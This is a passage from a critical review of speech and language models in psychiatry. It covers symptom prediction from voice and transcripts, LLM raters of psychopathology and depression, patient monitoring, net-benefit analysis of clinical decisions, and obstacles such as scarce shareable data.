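| Unusual thought content | 1.28 | 1.62 | 38% | 38% |

The models had smaller errors than guessing the average on every item, but only by 4% to 21%. On four of the eight items, guessing the average would also have given an error below 1.5, so an error of that size is not evidence of clinical value. Even these modest gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the final model for each item by its error on the test patients, from as many as 48 combinations of algorithm and features. There were only about 45 test patients, and about 32 for the five items that were not rated at the Turkish site or for part of the Chinese sample.

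### Illness or site?

A further reason for doubt is that average scores differed greatly between sites. Delusions, for example, averaged 1.7 among the Czech patients and 4.3 among the French ones. A model that recognised the language and predicted that site's average would therefore do fairly well without detecting any symptom. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation such a model would explain, calculated from the averages and spreads that He and colleagues give for each group of patients.

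The site alone explained more than the speech model for delusions, hallucinations, social withdrawal and mannerisms, and about as much for unusual thought content. The speech model did better on conceptual disorganisation, blunted affect and lack of spontaneity, the three items most audible in how a person talks. Delusions show mostly in what a person says, and these models had no transcripts.

The comparison is rough, since the last column covers all patients and the others cover the small test group. It shows that the models could have got most of their results by recognising sites, not that they did. Comparing each patient with others from the same site would test this. Differences between sites may also be partly artificial. Some sites used other scales, which the researchers converted to PANSS scores by formula, and He and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians at different sites apply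 the PANSS differently.

The evidence on languages is similarly limited because every language in the main test was also in the training data. The study shows that one model can serve many languages, but it provides little evidence about new ones. Errors were largest for French and Chinese and smaller for German, Dutch and both varieties of Spanish. Scores for several symptoms were high and varied widely among the French and some of the Chinese patients, which left more room for error.

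One small test on outside data included five older people in Spain, three of whom spoke Catalan, a language the models had not been trained on. Clinicians rated each person twice, about three months apart. He and colleagues consider the results surprisingly good except for hallucinations, where the error was 3.2 points, but the delusion predictions were also poor. The model scored all five people between 2.6 and 3.4 at both visits, while clinicians' ratings ranged from 1 to 5. It gave one person with no delusions 3.1 at the first visit, the same score as a person whose delusions a clinician rated 5. Its error for delusions was 1.64, slightly worse than the 1.55 that would have resulted from giving everyone the group's average.

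The same problem appeared in a milder form in the main test. Errors grew with severity for every symptom except social withdrawal, because the models kept their predictions within a narrow range and underestimated the highest scores. Severely ill patients were rare in the data, since some cannot give consent and others say too little to analyse. He and colleagues argue that errors on severe cases matter less for predicting relapse, because a severe relapse is obvious anyway and the useful warning is a small change while symptoms are mild. But that change is only a point or so, about the same as the models' typical error.

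All 453 patients had a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder. This avoids an easy comparison with healthy volunteers, but it leaves the main argument for predicting symptoms untested. Nobody knows whether the model for blunted affect would give a sensible score to a depressed patient with a flat voice.

### A hundred symptoms from a transcript

Language models can rate symptoms that show in a patient's words. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the AMDP's 100 items. Tobias Gradinger, one of the researchers, describes this as a deliberate move away from diagnoses and questionnaires (Central Institute of Mental Health, *Study provides initial evidence of AI's potential in psychopathological assessment*).

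The test used three interviews of 24 to 33 minutes, in which the same trained performer played a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, improvising the answers. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the AMDP system agreed on the correct rating for every item (present, absent or not assessable). The models read transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched the videos. Most clinicians watched only one. Most were still in training, and half had worked in psychiatry for three years or less.

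| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% |
| All three | 68% | 72% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were the best of ten models on these same interviews, so GPT-5.1's score is probably slightly inflated. The weakest models were right only about half the time. GPT-5.1 did about as well as one junior doctor but worse than a group of them. The doctors' most common answer was right for 231 of the 300 ratings (77%), against 216 for GPT-5.1, whose answers were also a vote over three runs.

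The clinicians and GPT-5.1 tended to make different mistakes. The clinicians' most common answer was "present" or "absent" 44 times when the experts had judged that the interview did not provide enough information to tell. GPT-5.1 made this mistake 33 times, but it also answered "not assessable" 28 times when the experts had judged the symptom absent, compared with three times for the clinicians. A wrong "absent" may mean that nobody asks about the symptom, whereas a wrong "not assessable" may lead the clinician to ask an extra question.

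This caution came partly from reading transcripts. Nine items, including blunted affect and restlessness, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases, and in the schizophrenia interview it got all nine wrong. Blunted affect was one of the symptoms that He and colleagues predicted best from sound. The symptoms a model can rate therefore depend on its input, and a transcript leaves out some of the most important signs of schizophrenia.

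Lenz and colleagues also simulated using the model to settle disagreements. Two clinicians who watched the same video disagreed on 35.5% of items. In these cases, choosing one of their answers at random was right 41 to 46% of the time, depending on the interview, and accepting GPT-5.1's answer was right 52 to 71% of the time. Random choice is a very low baseline because at most one of two conflicting answers is right, so it cannot be expected to succeed more than half the time. A third clinician is a fairer comparison. Board-certified clinicians were right 59 to 68% of the time, less often than the model on depression and mania and more often on schizophrenia, although only three of them had rated the schizophrenia interview.

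Three performances by one person can't show how a model would do with real patients. A system from UTHealth Houston and Yale adds the missing sound and video, but it too was tested on actors, who played patients with schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. According to the Polish news site Geekweek's *AI coraz lepiej radzi sobie z psychiatrią. Wyniki na poziomie lekarzy* (2026), the system analyses video with Qwen3-Omni, a neural network that processes speech and images as well as text. It rated ten parts of the mental state examination, such as mood, speech, delusions and the coherence of thought. Its overall assessment was close to that of teams of psychiatrists, but it made mistakes on individual parts, including appearance and subtle movements. These mistakes are a problem for the symptom proposal, which needs accurate individual ratings.

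Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues had 11 language models rate 15 kinds of symptom in 678 transcripts of real interviews with 373 people, 78% of whom were at high risk of psychosis. Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* that some of the models were around 80% accurate. If that is the share of people classified correctly, calling everyone high-risk would do almost as well, at 78%.

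### The same interview, different scores

In 1971, researchers found that American and British psychiatrists disagreed about patients after watching the same filmed interviews. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, looked for similar disagreement among language-model raters. Each rater combined one of 11 models with one of five sets of instructions, one of two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation) and one of several ways of answering and scoring, which made 880 raters in total. Every rater used the same 189 interviews to estimate participants' scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, and Lin compared these estimates with the participants' own answers.

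Lin measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores. Stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5% of the variation, and the choice of model for 30.0%. Most of the rest came from the other choices and from combinations of factors, such as models responding differently to the same answer format.

This was partly because Lin deliberately included some unusual raters, such as models told to answer as if they were the participant. But when Lin kept only one neutral wording, one answer format and one version of the transcript, which model gave the rating still mattered three times as much as which participant was being rated.

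Many of these raters would have looked good in an ordinary evaluation. The small models Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had typical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 for identifying people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would score that high. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The two models rank people about equally well, but Mistral gives nearly everyone a higher score, a problem Lin compares to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place.

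Some of the differences came from choices with no clinical meaning. In one answer format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points for the median model.

Lin used questionnaire answers from 40 participants to reset each rater's zero point so that it flagged about the right number of people. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but always answering "no" would have been right 70% of the time, because 70% of participants were below the threshold. Even after the adjustment, two raters that flagged similar numbers of people would often flag different ones.

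The main results held up in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory, but they may not hold for the strongest models. Licences for the interviews required Lin to run everything locally, so the largest model had about 20 billion parameters, and none of the models could reason at length before answering. The larger models Lin tested ranked people better, but the share they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points depending on the other choices. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study doesn't show that software is less consistent than people.

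### Which faults symptoms share with diagnoses

Symptom ratings avoid the problems caused by how diagnostic manuals combine symptoms. It does not matter that 227 symptom combinations qualify as major depression. Nor does it matter if two clinicians disagree about whether PTSD explains a patient's low mood, as long as both notice the low mood.

Clinicians disagree about symptoms as well as diagnoses. In the German study, two clinicians who had watched the same video gave the same answer for 65% of items, although there were only three possible answers. A model trained on such ratings can pick up the habits of one clinician or hospital, just as a model trained on diagnoses can.

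Noisy ratings must have held down the models' performance to some extent, as He and colleagues suggest, but they can't explain most of the shortfall. If two clinicians' ratings of the same patients correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent, a perfect model could explain 70% of the variation in either clinician's ratings. Even at a correlation of 0.5, it could explain half, whereas the models explained between 7% and 38%.

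Symptom scores also need cut-offs when someone has to act on them. Of the 14 earlier studies that He and colleagues found, ten had divided symptom scores into "low" and "high" before training a model. In *Precision psychiatry*, van Dellen (2023) objects to the similar practice of calling a patient a "responder" if symptoms fall by a fixed percentage. Improvement varies smoothly from patient to patient, so the cut-off is arbitrary, and the size of the change would be a better target. Van Dellen adds that patients may care more about other outcomes, such as their social lives, than about symptom scores.

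A score for one condition's symptoms may also reflect another condition. Lin's raters tracked participants' PTSD symptoms about as closely as their depression. Among people below the depression threshold, the raters flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so the data can't show whether the raters confused the conditions or the participants had both. Confusing them would be a serious error for a model that predicts a diagnosis, but it might be harmless for one that rates poor sleep or lack of energy, because those symptoms occur in both conditions. A total score combines these shared symptoms with more specific ones, which is a reason to keep the items separate.

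The strongest argument for predicting symptoms is that some of them are present in the recording. A minute of speech can be enough to tell whether someone's speech is slow, flat or disorganised, and a clinician who doubts the score can listen again. It may be impossible to tell from the same minute whether a depressed patient has ever been manic. The argument applies to disorganisation and blunted affect in a voice recording, or to guilt and hopelessness in a transcript of an interview that asked about them, but not to hallucinations in a recording of somebody describing a picture.

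### Following one patient over time

A model can also compare a patient's speech with their speech a month earlier. Speech differs widely between people for reasons unrelated to illness, such as age, accent and temperament, and most of these stay the same from one visit to the next.

Suppose speaking rate varies between healthy people with a standard deviation of 1, varies from day to day within one person with a standard deviation of 0.3, and falls by 0.5 when a person becomes depressed. Using one recording per person to distinguish depressed people from others gives an AUC of 0.63. Using the change between two recordings of the same person gives 0.80, because each person's usual speaking rate cancels out.

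A fixed error in the rater also cancels out when measuring change. If a model overestimates one patient's depression by four points every time, the change from one month to the next is still correct. Much of the disagreement Lin measured was of this kind, but the study had only one interview per person, so it could not test whether the error cancels out between interviews.

The results so far are weaker than the theory. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (Min, Yeum and colleagues, 2025) used 304 recordings from 92 patients with bipolar disorder at a hospital in Seoul, each recorded up to five times over a year. One model used single recordings to identify moderate or severe depression (17 or more on the Hamilton scale), with an AUC of 0.76. The other used the change in a patient's speech between consecutive visits to detect whether depression had returned,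 meaning that the score had risen from below 17 to 17 or more, with an AUC of 0.70.

Depression returned in only 24 of the 212 pairs of visits. The model had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 85%, so it would catch about 12 of the 24 and raise about 29 false alarms. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for always predicting that depression would not return. More than half of the patients had dropped out by the last visit, and those whose condition was worsening may have been the most likely to leave.

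Cut-offs caused trouble here too, because a rise from 16 to 17 counted as a recurrence but a rise from 17 to 24 did not. When Min and colleagues instead counted any rise of at least 50%, the AUC of the full speech model fell to 0.55, while the AUC of a words-only model rose from 0.34, worse than guessing, to 0.63. With so few recurrences, it is hard to say how much of this change is due to chance.

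When the researchers added 44 recordings of patients with major depression, the model based on single recordings did about as well as before (0.75), but the model based on changes dropped to 0.51, no better than guessing. Min and colleagues suggest that speech may change differently in bipolar and unipolar depression as depression returns. If so, monitoring would still depend partly on diagnosis, because a clinic would need to know which illness a patient has before choosing a model.

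Another way to handle such differences is to train a separate model for each patient. In *Clinical state tracking in serious mental illness through computational analysis of speech*, Arevian, Bone and colleagues (2020) asked 47 patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder or major depression to phone an automated line once or twice a week and say how they had been. After each call, the patient's case manager rated how the patient was doing from 1 to 10. A model trained on other patients produced scores that correlated with these ratings at 0.44. For the ten patients with at least 35 calls, models trained on the patient's own calls, from before and after the call being scored, reached a correlation of 0.78.

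The speech features that mattered differed almost completely from one patient to another but were fairly stable within each patient. In a bad week, one patient might say only a few words, while another might use many negative ones. Speech was informative about how a patient was doing, even though it did not indicate the diagnosis better than chance.

However, the case managers had listened to the calls or read the transcripts before giving their ratings, so the ratings partly reflect the same speech that the model analysed. Forecasting would be more useful, but the personal models' forecasts of the next period's ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.62, compared with 0.66 for simply using the patient's average rating. Collecting 35 calls also takes months, during which the patient has no personal model.

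Monitoring also requires the speaking tasks and software to stay the same between visits. In He and colleagues' outside test, the model's delusion score rose between two visits for all five people, although no clinician's rating rose and one fell. The second visit used fewer speaking tasks, mainly picture descriptions, which may explain the increase. Changing the software can have a similar effect. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different supporting software, the screening decision changed for 21% of participants in a typical configuration, though the interviews and instructions were identical. Lin therefore recommends that any change of model, wording or transcription be treated as creating a new instrument and tested again. A clinic that follows patients for years would have to keep an old model running, or have both the old and new models score the same patients for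 a period.

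## Matching a prediction to a clinical decision

A prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts differently because of it. Elvevåg (2023), in *Reflections on measuring disordered thoughts as expressed via language*, expects that speech software could automatically score parts of an assessment from the patient's home and may pick up subtle signs of illness. But Elvevåg warns that even a sensitive, reliable and efficient measure of disordered thought would face many obstacles before it became a tool that improves care. *Reflections on the nature of measurement in language-based automated assessments* (2022) criticises researchers for judging models mainly by how accurately they predict a task score or a diagnostic category.

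In late 2022, a group of psychiatrists, linguists, engineers, lawyers and ethicists met in Leiden to work out what clinicians might want from language-based tools. *Natural Language Processing Markers for Psychosis and Other Psychiatric Disorders* (Corona Hernández, Corcoran and colleagues, 2023) reports their list of uses. These include measuring symptoms, spotting early warning signs, tracking and choosing treatments, predicting relapse, violence and suicide, and diagnosis, "despite questionable validity". The group wanted any tool to draw on other clinical information as well as language, and to take clinicians little time to learn. It also wanted researchers to set out the arguments for and against changing current practice, including the costs. The paper noted that trials in routine care had not yet begun.

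Most items on the Leiden list are still predictions. A clinician who has an estimate of a patient's prognosis, for example, must then decide what to do about it.

### Five decisions

| Decision | What the clinician usually knows | Cost of missing someone | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | The complaint, the medical history, perhaps a short questionnaire | The illness goes untreated for longer | Worry, and a wasted appointment |
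| Assess further | The referral letter and questionnaire scores | Nobody asks about the main problem, or about a second one | An hour or so of a clinician's time |
| Start or change treatment | The diagnosis, earlier treatments and their side effects | The patient stays on a treatment that does not work | Side effects, or mania if a bipolar patient gets only an antidepressant |
| Watch for relapse | Often years of records, and how earlier relapses began | A crisis that an earlier visit might have prevented | A needless phone call, and staff who learn to ignore alerts |
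| Admit to hospital | The patient's present state, and who is at home to help | Injury or death | Loss of liberty, and a bed that somebody else needed |

Only 5 to 12% of people at high risk of psychosis come to the attention of specialist services before their first episode, according to figures cited in *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* (Oliver, Spada and colleagues, 2021). English early-intervention services turn down an average of 40% of the patients referred to them, and up to 90% in some areas, according to *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* (2025). Referral decisions could therefore be improved, but family doctors have no recordings to analyse. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (2026) cites the difficulty of collecting speech and writing outside research as a reason to use medical records instead.

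By the time of a first specialist assessment, clinicians have more information, and a model can easily end up predicting something already on file. Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, argue that clinicians need supportive cues more than diagnostic labels, but their own tests sort people into two groups. In the most realistic test, about 200 people at psychiatric intake answered questions aloud and spent half an hour completing questionnaires about depression, anxiety and ADHD. The model used their speech to predict who had scored above the questionnaire cut-offs, which a clinician could already see from the questionnaires. If the model were accurate enough, it might replace the questionnaires and save patients the half-hour. It might also detect problems that the questionnaires miss,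 but this test cannot show that because it treats the questionnaire results as correct.

To choose between treatments, clinicians need to know how a patient is likely to do on each. Corona Hernández and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional wording of depressed people's interviews predicted who would improve on psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Suppose 70% of people with the favourable wording improve, compared with 40% of the others. If the figures would be the same on an ordinary antidepressant, the wording identifies people who are likely to improve on either drug but doesn't help clinicians choose between them. To find out whether it can, researchers would have to record people's language, randomly assign them to one drug or the other, and test whether the difference in improvement between the drugs depends on the wording.

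A relapse warning depends on knowing which changes in speech signal worsening, and the evidence conflicts. In one study on the Leiden list, high-risk people's phrases became less similar in meaning before the onset of psychosis. But in *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025), which followed people over four time points, thought disorder was worse when the closest pair of neighbouring sentences was more alike. The studies used different measures and participants, but an alarm triggered only by falling similarity might miss some relapses. The content of what people write may be a better guide. In another study on the list, people with psychosis used more words about anger and death in their Facebook posts in the month before a relapse, and fewer about work, friends and health.

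Hospital staff also decide which inpatients to watch closely. Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, predicted violence from clinicians' notes at two Dutch institutions, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76. The AUCs were significantly lower when they applied a model from one institution to the other. A false alarm can harm a patient, because staff may restrict someone who would not have hurt anyone.

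Some outcomes are easier to predict than to act on. *Predicting high-cost care in a mental health setting* used the records of a large British provider to predict long hospital stays (AUC 0.63), readmission (0.59) and high service costs (0.85). Adding information that software extracted from the notes improved all three predictions. The cost prediction was the most accurate and may help a manager plan a budget, but a clinician cannot tell from it which treatment to offer a new patient.

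### Net benefit

Because the harms of a wrong prediction differ so much across the five decisions, no single accuracy figure can show whether a model is worth using for all of them. Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting, takes those harms into account.

It starts from p, the lowest probability at which a clinician would act. Suppose a psychiatrist would give a full assessment for psychosis to anybody with at least a 20% chance of having schizophrenia. Among 100 people with exactly that chance, 20 have schizophrenia and 80 do not. The psychiatrist is undecided about assessing them, so the good done to the 20 must just balance the cost of 80 needless assessments. One needless assessment therefore counts a quarter as much as one person found. In general it counts p/(1 − p) as much:

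net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × p / (1 − p)

The earlier example of 1,000 referrals, including 150 people with schizophrenia, illustrates this. In its least favourable version, where many other patients sound like those with schizophrenia, the model flags an average of 127.5 people correctly and 382.5 wrongly. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients of assessing nobody, everybody, or only those the model flags.

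| p | Nobody | Everybody | Flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 114.6 | 111.6 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 55.6 | 85.0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −62.5 | 31.9 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −214.3 | −36.4 |

At p = 0.20, using the model is the best choice. Its benefit equals that of finding about 32 people with schizophrenia with no needless assessments. At p = 0.30, using it does more harm than good, and the clinic should assess nobody on this basis. At p = 0.04, assessing everybody is slightly better than using the model.

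The model is useful only to psychiatrists whose threshold for acting is a probability of schizophrenia between about 5% and 25%. A quarter of the flagged patients have schizophrenia, so a psychiatrist who wants a higher probability before acting should ignore the flag. Of the 490 patients the model does not flag, 22.5 (4.6%) have schizophrenia, so a psychiatrist who would act at a lower probability should assess them as well.

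A comparison with healthy people can also lead to the wrong advice. A researcher who had measured a specificity of 0.90 on healthy volunteers would expect 85 false positives instead of 382.5. At p = 0.30, the net benefit would seem to be 91 per 1,000, and the researcher would recommend the model even though using it in this clinic is worse than using no model.

If the model gives probabilities as well as flags, a clinic with a higher p can raise the cut-off, which might make the model useful again. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated for the clinic's own patients.

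Comparing the model with assessing everybody or nobody is also a weak test, because no clinic does either. Suppose a psychiatrist reads the referral letters and picks out 120 of the 150 people with schizophrenia and 150 of the others. At p = 0.20, this selection has a net benefit of 82.5, compared with 31.9 for the model. The model could still help with patients whose letters are vague, but a study would have to compare selection using the letters alone with selection using both the letters and the model.

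Net benefit also assumes that acting on a prediction does some good. If the people a clinic identifies wait a year for treatment, each true positive is worth much less than the formula implies.

### When two groups are enough

Rocca and colleagues' objection to binary classifiers is fair for diagnosis. But several decisions in the first table have only two options, such as whether to refer somebody or whether to phone a patient this week, and a binary classifier suits them well.

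A family doctor who suspects a mental illness during screening does not need to know at once which one it is, because the next step is a longer conversation or a referral either way. Signs that several illnesses share are therefore useful for screening, even though they cause errors in diagnostic models.

The earlier two-sign model, trained to tell condition A from health, flagged 79% of people with A, 74% of people with B and 21% of healthy people. Suppose a family practice has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have A, 50 have B and 900 are healthy. The model would flag about 266 of them. Only 15% of those flagged would have A, so the model is a poor test for A. But 29% would have either A or B, compared with 10% of the whole practice. If a doctor would ask further questions once the probability of either illness reached 10%, using the model would have a net benefit of 55.5 per 1,000 patients,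 compared with zero for questioning everybody or nobody.

The example favors the model because some people in a waiting room are in pain, grieving or short of sleep, and may sound ill without having a psychiatric condition. A fair test would record everyone who attends and compare the model with a short questionnaire that the doctor can give patients in the waiting room at almost no cost.

Training a model on two groups is also enough for some decisions in specialist care, provided they are the groups the clinician has to tell apart. For example, a psychiatrist considering an antidepressant alone has to distinguish bipolar from unipolar depression, so a model for that decision should be trained on patients with each.

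A two-group model is the wrong choice when a patient could have any of several conditions that require different actions, or may need two treatments at once. Somebody with a first episode of psychosis might have schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, psychotic depression or a drug-induced psychosis, which call for different treatment plans. A model that predicts only whether the patient has schizophrenia can't distinguish among the other diagnoses.

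### Tools built around a decision

Few research groups have built a model for a particular clinical decision and then tried it in a clinical service. The best-known attempts differ in whether they use the patient's own words and in how close they have come to routine use.

| Tool | Decision | Patient's own words? | Use in care | Change that researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South London calculator | Refer to a clinic for people at high risk of psychosis | No | One-year trial run | Replies from clinicians |
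| Limbic chatbot, England | Seek talking therapy, and which questionnaires to fill in | Yes | Routine | More people referring themselves |
| Dutch intake classifier | Which treatment programme to offer | Yes | None reported | None |
| Danish progression model | Whether to look again for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | No, clinicians' notes | None reported | None |
| Birmingham crisis model | Whom to contact before a crisis | No | Six-month trial run | Clinicians' opinions of the alerts |

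The South London calculator estimates the risk of psychosis in patients whom a large NHS trust is already treating for something else. It uses age, sex, ethnicity and first diagnosis, and allows the effect of age to differ between men and women. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* (2019) explains that the calculator's developers chose information that clinicians already record, so that the software could screen everybody without extra work. In two groups of 54,716 and 13,702 patients, it scored 0.79 and 0.73 on Harrell's C, a measure similar to the AUC for events that happen over time.

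Oliver and colleagues, who include the model's developers, ran it on live records from May 2018 to April 2019. It screened 3,722 new patients and flagged 117 whose risk of psychosis within two years was at least 5%. The researchers contacted the clinicians of 115 of these patients by email and then by phone. Clinicians replied about 89 of them (77%), in 30 cases only after a phone call, and referred 39 for a specialist assessment. Many of the others were too acutely ill for a research interview.

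The study's main outcome was clinicians' replies, and it shows that they will answer such alerts when a research team chases them for a reply. Its figures also allow a rough estimate of accuracy. Within six months, 38 of the screened patients had developed psychosis, including nine of the 101 flagged patients whom the researchers could follow up. The calculator had therefore flagged about a quarter of the cases, with about ten false alarms for each case it flagged. A clinician who would act at a 5% risk should accept up to 19 false alarms per case. More of the flagged patients may develop psychosis by the two-year mark. However, Oliver and colleagues call their 5% threshold arbitrary and do not recommend it for clinical use.

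Flagging everyone with bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic disorder might have worked nearly as well as the calculator. Of the 88 flagged patients whom Oliver and colleagues describe in detail, 62 had bipolar disorder and 22 had a brief psychotic disorder. Among everyone screened, 145 people had one of these two diagnoses. Comparing the simpler rule with the calculator would show what age, sex and ethnicity add. The study had no group of patients without alerts, so it cannot show whether alerts led to earlier treatment. *New Electronic Health Records Screening Tools to Improve Detection of Emerging Psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, 2021) describes a successor, DETECT, which updates its predictions over time.

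Limbic, a British company, makes the only tool in the table that both uses patients' language and has reached routine care. Its chatbot lets people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the English service for anxiety and depression. It asks them to describe their problem, predicts which disorder is likely, and offers the questionnaire for that disorder. A clinician still assesses them. In Nature Medicine in 2024, Johanna Habicht and colleagues, most of them from Limbic, compared services that adopted the chatbot with similar services that did not, using data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% in services with the chatbot, compared with 6% in the others. Among people from ethnic minorities, referrals rose by 29% in services with the chatbot.

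Because the services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The result also provides little evidence about the prediction. Many people said in feedback that they liked not having to talk to a human, so the chatbot may have attracted them simply by offering easy access to the services. An ordinary online conversation without a model might have done the same.

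The Dutch classifier addresses the next step, choosing a treatment. Interapy, an online clinic, offers separate programmes for different problems. New patients fill in a questionnaire, and a therapist then interviews them by phone and picks a programme. Wiegersma, Hidajat and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Web-Based Treatment Intake for Multiple Mental and Substance Use Disorders*, trained a model to predict the therapist's choice from three written answers about the patient's symptoms, goals and recent life events. The data came from 5,863 patients in seven groups, with no healthy controls. The model chooses from the same options as the therapist, for the same kind of patient, and in this respect the study is one of the best designed in the field.

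The model chose correctly for 49% of the 1,173 test patients, compared with 19% for always choosing one of the largest groups. It did worst on substance use (33%) and anxiety (35%), and it often confused mood disorders with somatic symptom disorders, in which physical complaints cause great distress. Patients in both groups write that they are tired. The model did much better on eating disorders, finding 41 of the 50 patients and wrongly flagging only 14 of the other 1,123. Those other patients also had psychiatric problems, so a yes-or-no question about one condition can work well in a clinic if patients with that condition use distinctive words.

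The benefit to the therapist is less clear. Interapy's questionnaire has no scale for eating problems, so the text fills a gap. But the predictive words are ones like "binge" and "bulimia", which a therapist would notice too. The three answers average 70 words in total and take less than a minute to read, and the phone interview follows anyway. Adding a question about eating to the form might achieve as much. Wiegersma and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot assign two disorders to one patient, and they recommend a multi-label model.

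In JAMA Psychiatry in 2025, Lasse Hansen, who also led the Danish speech study, and colleagues predicted which of 24,449 psychiatric patients would have their diagnosis change to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Clinicians' notes were especially informative. The AUC was 0.64 at hospitals that had not supplied training data. When the model flagged 4% of visits, 13% of the flags were right, and it caught 9% of the cases. By the reasoning above, such a flag could help only a clinician who would act at a probability between about 5% and 13%. A threshold that low may be reasonable for asking about past mania, but hardly for prescribing lithium.

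For the relapse decision, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, estimated the risk of a crisis within the next 28 days. Some of them work for the company Koa Health and others for the Birmingham NHS trust whose patients they studied. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 58% of crises, but its positive predictive value, averaged over the possible cut-offs, was only about 16%, so most alerts would be false. That could be acceptable if the response to an alert is a phone call, which takes little effort. In a six-month trial run, clinicians found the predictions useful in 64% of cases, but the study did not test whether patients had fewer crises.

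Hospitals have been quicker to adopt language software that makes no predictions. Johns Hopkins clinicians have used AI transcription for more than a year, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026). Psychiatrists there are also developing PhippsBot, which would question new patients by text and write a report for the psychiatrist to read before the interview, without making any decisions. The transcription tools had no more evidence behind them than the prediction models. Roy Adams, who has a grant to study the tools at Johns Hopkins, says "we just don't have an evidence base" for the belief that they improve care or leave it unchanged. His study will examine whether they change what clinicians record about mental health symptoms. If they do, models trained on older clinical notes, like the Danish one, may need retraining.

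## Other reasons these models are not in use

Something other than a mismatch with clinical work must be keeping language-based models out of clinics, at least some of the time. The Dutch classifier that picks a treatment programme is designed to answer a question therapists have about their own patients, yet its developers report no use in care. The most likely reasons are a shortage of data, poor results on new groups of people, and the cost of turning a model into a product that a regulator will authorise and somebody will pay for.

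### Recordings that researchers cannot share

Researchers can remove a patient's name from a recording of her describing her hallucinations, but anyone who knows her will still recognise her voice. Privacy laws in Europe and the United States restrict the sharing of these recordings, and many patients don't want theirs made public. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 89 clinical datasets that could be used to train mental health software. The counts in that list show that language data are much harder to get than brain data.

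| Type of data | Public | On application | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, transcripts or other text | 6 | 13 | 38 |
| Video alone | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Brain scans and recordings of brain activity | 15 | 4 | 7 |

Two thirds of the language datasets are private, so usually only the institution that collected them can use them. One of the six public datasets is just a list of words rated by how strongly people associate each with anxiety.

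Language datasets that cover several diagnoses are even scarcer. Of the 57 language datasets, 14 cover more than one disorder, usually depression with anxiety or PTSD, and most of these were set up for yes-or-no questions. Only three sort people among different diagnoses. Two of them are private, one with phone calls from 37 people and the other with 143 Turkish participants. The third, by Aich and colleagues, is public, but it consists of role-played scenes, and they do not want anyone to use it for automatic diagnosis. The review will have missed some datasets, and its search terms did not include autism, but an outside team training a model for differential diagnosis would still have very little data to start from.

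Mandal and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and shares only the updated parameters, so recordings stay at the hospital. An attacker can sometimes work out parts of the data from these updates. Adding random noise protects against this, but it often makes models worse when datasets are small, and most datasets in this field have fewer than 200 participants. The review's other suggestion is synthetic data, meaning invented conversations. Most existing ones are in English or Chinese and have text but no audio. They may also make the diagnosis too obvious, as some of the simulated patients in the interview studies seem to have done.

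A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because some teams have had plenty. The Danish model that predicts a change of diagnosis and the largest Chinese test of language models each used thousands of patients' records, but neither group reports routine use. Large language models can name dozens of disorders without any training recordings, and they have not come into use for diagnosis either.

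### New speakers, new tasks, new languages

Even a team with enough recordings has usually made them in one place, with one speaking task and in one language. Rybner, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal markers of autism*, trained the kinds of models that earlier papers had found promising, then tested how well they generalized. On other participants from the same study, the models did about as well as the earlier papers had reported, though the results varied a good deal from study to study. They did poorly on a different but similar task, even with the same participants, and failed completely on a separate study in another language.

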